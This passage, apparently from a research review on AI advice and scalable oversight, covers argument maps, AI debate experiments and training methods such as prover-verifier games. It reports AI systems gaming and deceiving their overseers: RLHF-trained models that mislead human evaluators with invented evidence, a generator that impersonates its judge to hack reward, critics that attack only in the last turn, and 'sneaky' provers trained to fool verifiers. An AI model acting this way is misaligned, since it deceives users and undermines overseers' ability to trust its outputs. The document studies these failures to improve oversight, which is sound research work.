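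*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) describes an editable map for people who work with large sets of documents. It follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates a claim from the evidence for it and from the "warrant", the often unstated rule that makes the evidence relevant. The map also has boxes for support for the warrant, limits on the claim and possible rebuttals. The AI can propose changes, but they enter the working map only when the user accepts them. The user can also set a piece of evidence aside to see what support remains.

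The researchers illustrate the system with the question of whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The AI finds 16 pieces of evidence in favour and four against. Twelve of the 16 come from four studies in mice. In the clinical trial, 27.7% of patients responded when doctors added the drug to an existing treatment, compared with 36.0% on the existing treatment alone. No paper states the warrant, which is the assumption that the results in mice also apply to patients, so the system marks it as inferred. The user can then doubt that assumption and still accept all the results in mice.

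The example also shows why counting boxes is unsafe. DF-QuAD ignores any correlation between supporters, an error known as correlation neglect. Twelve supporters with a strength of 0.3 each would give a combined support of 0.99, even if they all depended on the same doubtful step from mice to people. GroundWork doesn't use DF-QuAD. It counts the items for and against a claim and has a language model write a new judgment after the user makes changes, so it lacks the proved guarantees about the direction of change.

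Vink and colleagues showed GroundWork to four professionals, in consulting, product development, law and immunology, in guided sessions of about an hour. The participants recognised the parts of the map from their own work and valued being able to trace a claim to its source. But they distinguished an argument's role from its weight. The lawyer gave a supreme court ruling precedence over rulings from lower courts, and the immunologist discounted papers that had not been peer reviewed. Two participants worried about handing over the work of organising the material, which also helped the consultant learn to understand the documents. Vink and colleagues did not compare GroundWork with other tools or measure accuracy or time.

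None of these studies shows how often people edit a map when making a real decision. The Freedman, ArgLLM-App and ArgEval papers report no user studies, and Wang and colleagues' maps were read-only. Vasileiou and colleagues favour this kind of system, but they leave open whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working without the AI. The people who argued with an AI about university applicants did use the chance to change its assessments, but they took much longer.

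People who do edit a map may do so to justify a decision they have already made. A physician who has decided against treatment can bring the original score of 0.65 below 0.5 by cutting the strength of the lab result from 0.8 to just under 0.2, or by raising that of the bedside observation from 0.6 to just over 0.9. The proved guarantees make this easier, because the user always knows which way to move each slider. Researchers have not yet measured how often this happens, and it would be hard to detect, because a physician with good private evidence might make the same edits.

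Designers could discourage such edits by hiding the conclusion's score until the user has finished, and by asking for a reason whenever they remove an argument or change its strength. GroundWork already keeps a separate, read-only record of the arguments it extracted from the documents. A colleague could compare that record with the edited map and ask why the lab result is missing.

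## Does hearing two opposed AIs help a person judge?

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposed answers and a person decides which is right. An argument map leaves the user to find the weak claim, whereas in a debate a second AI looks for it. In two recent experiments, people's accuracy rose by 7 and 16 percentage points after they followed a debate. But both experiments compared debate with a single AI that argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so they don't show that debate works better than ordinary AI advice.

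### From a whole question to one small point

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person judges which agent gave the most true and useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents advising a traveller, who is also the judge, on where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the traveller's mind. The traveller would have forgotten about the passport without Alice's objection, and wouldn't have known about the expedited service without Bob's answer.

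Each agent attacks the claim that looks weakest in the other's case, so the dispute follows a single line of argument to a point the traveller can check. The agents never list everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the average temperature. Alice loses if it switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, because Bob's answer was good enough to defeat the original one.

Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win is to be honest. They designed the debate game mainly for training models, and someone who uses the trained model might see only its answer. But people can also use a debate as advice, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the original proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI.

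### Why a short debate can settle a long calculation

Irving and colleagues use counting primes to show how a judge could check a calculation too long to follow. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. She must then split her total between the two halves of the range, and claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The upper half contains only two, so Bob points to it. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the last four numbers. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check.

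The judge only has to add up Alice's figures at each step and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For a range of about a billion numbers, halving it 30 times would be enough. If Alice gives the right total at the start, Bob has no false claim to point to.

In the general result, the judge can carry out only quick checks, meaning checks whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Without a debate, such a judge can assess an answer if it comes with evidence that is quick to verify. Problems of this kind are called NP. With a debate between two perfect players, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes every problem in NP and, most experts believe, many more.

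The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge's quick checks are reliable. Irving and colleagues present the proof only as an analogy for debates in ordinary language before a human judge.

### One claim to check, one verdict to give

In a debate, the opposing AI picks out the part of the advice worth checking, so a user deciding which parts to accept does not have to check them all. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who had to check every part of a factual claim did no better than people who saw only the AI's verdict. The opposing AI also has a reason to mention what the first AI left out, unlike a single system that lists evidence for and against an answer.

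The judge still gives only one verdict, on which side won. That works for the primes, because every figure is part of a sum and one false figure makes the total wrong. It works less well when several independent reasons support a conclusion. Suppose one AI argues for treating the physician's patient and cites the abnormal lab result and the pattern in the records. The other AI argues against treatment and shows that the records come from much older patients, so the physician rejects the pattern. On the evidence in the file, the lab result alone still gives an 80% probability of disease, above the 75% threshold for treatment, so the AI that was right about the records was wrong about the treatment.

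Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. They recognise that this is a problem for conclusions that combine several pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. The physician would then receive something close to a list of claims, each with a stated confidence, and an objection to any confidence that is too high.

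### Early experiments and the hidden text

In the 2018 paper's one small test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two agents argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels, the judge chose the correct one 88.9% of the time. Random pixels are an easy baseline to beat, however. A later post, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, compares debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single assigned answer, right or wrong. With judges trained for the task, the two methods did about equally well. With a judge that couldn't adapt, consultancy's results got worse as the agents became more capable, while debate's stayed about the same.

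Experiments with text gave mixed results, summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

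Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking. This is a limitation if debate is meant to help people verify reasoning they can already see. It matters less for advice, because an AI adviser often has material its user has never read, like the records in the physician's case.

### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

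Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people who already hold firm views. In the study, 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged whether claims were true. A claim might be that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, using reference sources, and the judge could question either copy. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned side. Each protocol had 448 sessions of about 11 minutes.

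| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both judges with mainstream beliefs and sceptics. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the smaller difference could be due to chance. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The pattern of sceptics' answer changes didn't differ significantly between debate and consultancy.

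Consultancy also made people more confident in their mistakes. Among mainstream judges who were wrong before and after the session, confidence rose by 20 points after consultancy and by about 10 after debate. Debate led to a better Brier score than consultancy, 0.231 compared with 0.335, but that is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 50% confidence. Judges in both conditions were overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

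### Judges who know little about the subject

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people don't know well, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each person first said which of two general statements was true, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one. The person then chose between two more specific statements, followed a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The AI was Claude Opus 4.5, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

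| Protocol | People | Right before | Right after | Mean confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

The rise after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy again increased confidence, this time with no gain in accuracy at all.

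The groups started from different points, which weakens the comparison. The consultancy group began at 50%, the score expected from guessing between two statements, while the debate group began well below that. Most of the debate group's gain came from people who held the false general belief. They went from 9 right answers out of 45 to 20, so they were still wrong more often than right. People with the same belief in the consultancy group started at 37.5%, so they had less room to improve. The whole debate group finished with 53 right answers out of 92, and guessing would produce a score at least that high about 9% of the time. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance.

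Carro and colleagues also tested whether people would apply what they had learned from a debate to a related question. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flights in the 1970s, for example, a participant might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. These participants' final accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as that of people who answered the debated question, and the researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transferred. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the true difference between the two groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

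### Why debate did better than a single adviser

The published percentages from both experiments make it possible to work out how many people changed their minds in each direction.

| Experiment and protocol | First wrong, then corrected | First right, then abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
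| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Far fewer people gave up a right answer with debate than with consultancy, though debate didn't correct more mistakes in either experiment. A person who starts with the right answer always hears an AI defend it in a debate, whereas a consultant on the wrong side argues only against it.

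People judging a debate also can't score well just by agreeing with an AI, because one AI is right and the other is wrong. The gain after a debate is therefore better evidence than a gain after ordinary advice that people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Real advisers don't argue for a randomly chosen side, as the consultant did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, where it was right in 218 of the 448 sessions. People ended with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same with a consultant that was right more often, people would do as well with consultancy as with debate (70.1% correct) once the consultant was right about 70% of the time, and better above that. People might also trust a more accurate consultant more. A fair test of debate as a form of advice would compare it with an AI that gives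 the answer it rates as most likely.

### What the judge must do with a criticism

Elasky and colleagues ran a fairer comparison of this kind, but with AI models as judges. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed and why, so neither side had to defend an assigned answer. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

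In three of the five pairings of models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The gain came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

In each successful pairing, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the unsuccessful pairings, the two were about equally good, so the critic could add little. The judges in the successful pairings also usually worked through the problem themselves to see whether the critic was right. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it summarised what the two sides had said instead of checking it. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues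 can't separate the effect of a more accurate critic from that of a judge that checks the criticism, or rule out that more capable models simply do better.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals hardly ever changed the verdict. A person may therefore need only an answer and one independent criticism of it, not a full debate. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

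Carro and colleagues' AI judges gained little from debate in most settings. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, AI judges given the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

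### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate works only if the honest side can find the false claim. Suppose Alice defends a false answer with a 20-step argument, and exactly one step is flawed. Bob knows that the answer is false but can't tell which step is at fault. If he has to pick one to attack, he has a 5% chance of picking the flawed step, and otherwise the judge finds nothing wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, credit Beth Barnes with describing the problem in 2020, after such arguments had arisen unplanned in practice.

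In their solution, Alice, the prover, breaks the argument into claims, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns each claim a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, Bob can give every step a 95% probability. Alice doesn't know which step is wrong either, so on average she can't show that any of his estimates is off, and Bob wins. This moves the burden of finding a flaw from the honest critic to whoever made the argument.

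Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. However, the protocol also rejects some good arguments. An honest prover is sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. For example, suppose a conclusion requires 20 independent claims to all be true. If each claim has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has a chance of about 82%, but at 95% each it falls to 36%. The prover would have to find a more stable argument, such as one in which several separate tests each support the conclusion.

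A July 2026 revision of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an early version. The result is mathematical, and they don't test whether people can follow such a debate. The debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment were also too short to contain the long arguments that cause the problem.

### Judges who keep making the same mistake

A debate can also end at a claim that looks simple but the judge gets wrong. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe. If most people make the same mistake, a debater who wants to win can steer the debate towards it.

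*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests letting the critic overturn the judge's answers to a small, fixed share of questions. The other side can then win only with an argument that still holds after those changes. But someone has to decide which set of questions the share is measured over, because a judge may be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, yet skilled debaters could make most of their debates end on questions from that 1%.

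Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges. Carro and colleagues tried this by sorting people who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiment. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study. Letting people discuss the question after a debate made them more confident but no more accurate.

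Voting can correct mistakes that judges make independently, but it helps against a common mistake only if enough of the judges don't make it. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 35% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' data, groups in which most people began with the true general belief were right 86.1% of the time after a debate and a weighted vote, compared with 44.4% for groups in which most people began with the false belief.

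### When the judge knows something the debaters don't

Both remedies treat a judge who disagrees with the debaters as a source of error, but the judge may have evidence that the debaters lack. Suppose the traveller's passport arrived this morning. Alice's objection to Bali is wrong, and the traveller can reject it even though neither AI has this information. This case is easy because the AIs happened to argue about something the traveller knew. If the traveller has a medical reason to avoid hot weather, the AIs may argue only about passports and never mention the heat.

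In the physician's case, the AI that argues for treatment can point to the lab result and the record pattern. The opposing AI can find nothing false in either claim and has no access to the bedside observation that the patient looks well. A physician who follows the rules of the game should declare the first AI the winner but should not treat, because the bedside observation lowers the probability of disease from 92% to 67%. A jury of colleagues who had read only the file could outvote the one person who had seen the patient, as the AI and the second physician did in the hybrid confirmation tree.

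One option is to let the judge tell the debaters what they are missing. Rahman and colleagues' judges could have done this because they had a turn in every round. Elasky and colleagues report that letting an AI judge ask questions made no significant difference in a preliminary test, but that judge had no extra evidence to contribute. The physician must also recognise that the observation matters and put it into words, which is hard when it is only an impression that the patient looks well. Another option is to ask the judge which claims held up in the debate, and to make the decision separately. The physician could then accept both claims and still decide against treatment because of the bedside observation.

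None of these experiments tested either reply. The hidden-text studies gave the extra information to the debaters, not the judges. Carro and colleagues chose subjects that participants were unlikely to know about and told them not to consult other sources. Their study and Rahman and colleagues' study measured judges' prior beliefs, but a prior belief isn't evidence about the case at hand. A test like the one suggested for citations would need only a small change to the hidden-text design. Researchers could give each judge a decisive paragraph that neither debater has read, and let half of the judges pass it on.

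## How can a model be trained to give advice that can be checked?

In the two recent debate experiments, people judged general-purpose AI models that were told to debate but not specially trained for it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. It is one of several methods that reward a model for answers that stand up to checking. Researchers want such methods because the usual reward, human approval, can favour answers that only look right.

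### Approval without correctness

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the training encourages both.

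Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic demonstration of this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to choose between two answers, with the story and the model's argument available, or ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

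| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

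Training hardly changed how often the models were right. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence for them. Their wrong programs were harder to read because they had fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed.

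Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They report that the reward models never saw the stories, and that the model in training saw only a short extract. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the extracts didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When the three researchers supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

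They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the human evaluations. In one of their control runs, they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, and accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the original model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't fully explain why accuracy fell.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that hiding the story from the reward model was realistic because people with limited time can't check long documents either. But the original paper didn't mention the missing text and presented the set-up as ordinary RLHF, so it is weak evidence about how ordinary RLHF behaves. It may be better evidence about training on ratings from people who can't see what the AI saw. A physician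 who rates an AI's advice has never read the records behind it, so if a developer trained the AI on those ratings, it would be rewarded for making claims about the records that sound plausible.

Stronger evidence links persuasion to inaccuracy when persuasion is the explicit goal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with AI models instructed to persuade them. In one method, the AI drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. The training and prompting methods that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate.

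The most persuasive of the eight strategies was to supply facts and evidence. With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. These models had orders to persuade, so the study doesn't show what training on approval would do. But it does show that an AI can persuade people by giving them many separate claims, which is also what decomposed advice does. (Preference data can also teach a model to give in to its users, a failure that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses.)

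### Training a prover against a verifier

One alternative is to reward a model for convincing a checker while another model tries to fool that checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They call a solution legible if people can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

Suppose a clinic has four shelves with 12 boxes of gloves on each, and the staff use nine boxes. A helpful solution is 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 9 = 39. A deceptive solution is 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 36 = 12, based on the unstated assumption that the staff took nine boxes from each shelf. The arithmetic in the deceptive solution is correct, so a checker has to compare it with the question to find the error.

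A large model, the prover, writes both kinds of solution, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores them. Training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier studies right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers, and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it does best with solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it does best with solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
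3. The prover's new solutions replace some of the old ones in the verifier's training material, and a fresh verifier learns from the new mixture.

The game is designed to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could produce. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties are achievable, but their proof assumes idealised players, which real models only approximate.

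For comparison, the researchers first trained a prover for correct answers alone. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. In the prover-verifier game, contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, the solutions were as legible as the untrained prover's and correct much more often.

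The prover trained in the game wrote legible solutions but got about 60% of problems right, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

The results with people are encouraging because no person took part in the training, yet training solutions to be easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check. Unfortunately, the sneaky solutions that fooled better verifiers also seemed harder for contractors to catch, although that evidence comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A single model played both the helpful and sneaky roles, with only its instructions changed, so a developer who used this method would also have trained a model that can deceive well.

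Training worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that range, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. If verifiers stand in for people, advice from a model trained to be legible to a specialist might still be hard for a patient to check.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

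The legibility tax arises partly because one model has to both find the answer and present it in a checkable form. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give these tasks to separate models. They first train a solver only to be correct, then leave it unchanged. A translator then rewrites each solution for the verifier, keeping the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator tries to convince the verifier of a wrong answer, and is given the true answer so that it can avoid it.

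They also change the definition of completeness so that the verifier must accept the translation whenever the answer is correct, but the answer doesn't always have to be correct. This is more realistic because a model can give checkable solutions to some problems and wrong answers to others.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
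| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But the comparison with the ordinary game overstates the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game fell much further behind its solver than Kirchner and colleagues' version did, perhaps because, as Kim and Lee acknowledge, its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

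There is less evidence that the translations are easier to check. They generally became shorter and better structured, and the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the second verifier than the first. But nobody has yet tested whether people can check them. The translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total, so a reader needs to spot the error in a tidy write-up.

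Translation also makes advice harder to accept in part, because the reasons a translator lists may not be the ones that produced the solver's recommendation. An argument map that a model builds for an existing answer has the same problem. A physician who rejects one of the listed reasons still doesn't know what the solver would have recommended without it. To make the advice contestable, the system would have to send the rejected claim back to the solver and get a new answer.

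### Training against a critic

Debate training replaces a verifier that checks answers privately with an opposing model that states its objections where the judge can read them. An early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), found that AI judges answered reading questions more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. The judges' accuracy did not improve when a single model, called a consultant, was trained to persuade them.

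*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to more capable models at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. A generator proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and a critic (the same model with different instructions) argued against it. A weaker judge, which was not updated during training, then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six of the eight votes were for "correct", the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

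The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised peak accuracy by only about two points, which was 45% of the possible gain. Its effect after the peak matters more, because a developer who has no true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so wouldn't know when to stop training. When training continued past the peak without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. Accuracy held steady when there was a critic, and the judge stayed reliable for longer.

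The run without a critic is also cleaner evidence of the approval problem than the disputed story experiment, though its judge was an AI. The generator learned to add text impersonating the judge, and did so in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a form of decomposition in which the generator had to write its solution in short, numbered steps, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics. Breaking the solution into steps didn't stop the model from learning to exploit the judge.

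A critic's objection did help, and a smaller experiment suggests the same. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used ten programming problems, with up to 20 attempts at each. Picking the attempts that best convinced a judge lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Optimising the critic as well brought only small gains, which could be due to chance.

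In their experiment, Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques to keep the game balanced. Without word limits, the critic came to win almost every time because the judge favoured long critiques. But the limits also left critics less room to explain a subtle error, which could be a serious problem when the advice is about a complicated case.

### Better answers, less honest critics

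In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result from a similar game. Their proposer became more accurate, and with a weak judge it improved more than a model trained without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with a solution at first and then condemn it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

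Kenton and colleagues partly attribute the difference to the task. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems it was given, and they limited how much it could write while reasoning. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game, which always rewarded the critic for attacking and let it speak last. They ran the main comparison with only one random seed and spent more effort on the debate instructions than on the single model's, so the comparison can't show how much debate itself helped.

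A proposer can improve even while its judge gets worse, because a judge can be good enough for training and still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. Correct solutions still earn four times as much reward on average, so training favours them. But someone who relied on the judge's verdicts would throw away 80% of the correct solutions.

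In a blog post about the Google DeepMind experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) explain that they would show users only the generator's first answer. The critic is there to improve that answer, and they accept that its objections may be deceptive. This is reasonable if the user wants one reliable answer, but it would be a mistake to show the critic's objections to a physician as advice on which claims to doubt.

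An honest critic is harder to train. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded critics for recognising whether solutions were right, the critics learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded critics for convincing the judge of the truth, progress was slow, possibly because the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade. A critic that can recognise a false claim may still be unable to show the person who has to decide that it is false.

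Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that the problem with debate is its incentive, because debaters do best by persuading the judge, which isn't always the same as being right. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues recommend confirming that the critic is more accurate than the judge, and that the judge actually checks the criticisms, before using debate to supply rewards for a new kind of task.

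### Rewards for single claims

Debate and prover-verifier games give one reward for a whole answer, but training can also score each claim in the answer separately. In a simple version, the model gains one point for each supported claim and loses three for each unsupported one. Including a claim then raises the model's expected score only if the claim has more than a 75% chance of being supported.

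Checking every claim during training takes a lot of work. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to pick out the point in an answer most likely to be wrong, and an external checker then tests that point. Training rewards the generator for leaving fewer faults and the critic for finding real ones. It doesn't reward the critic for harsh criticism alone, because the checker decides whether the fault exists.

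Counting supported claims still favours safe and trivial ones. "The patient has had a blood test" counts as much as a claim that should change the treatment. A longer list of true but unimportant claims would also take longer to read and might make the advice more persuasive.

Another approach is to reward honest statements of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a reward of this form:

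reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% confidence, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. The model does best by finding answers that are likely to be right and then reporting its confidence honestly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, bring confidence down to the level of single claims by training a model to attach a score to each statement in a long answer.

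*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a model to write text that helps readers make accurate predictions. The model writes a passage with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A simulated reader uses the passage to assign probabilities to the answers to a related question, and the model gets a higher reward when those probabilities are accurate. This is closer to the purpose of advice than a reward for pleasing the reader.

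Even when an AI's claims are perfectly calibrated, a physician must still work out how much each claim should change their estimate and how the claims depend on each other. The AI may be 99% sure that most past patients with a similar history had the disease, but in the running example this pattern multiplies the odds by only 3. If two linked premises are each 80% likely to be true, the chance that both are true could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

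### What would a reward for partial acceptance need?

The objectives described so far reward a correct answer, a checker's correct verdict on it, supported claims or accurate forecasts. None directly rewards a model when users accept its true claims, reject its false ones and combine what they accepted with their own evidence. A verifier may correctly reject a whole solution because of one bad step, but a physician may want to keep the other steps.

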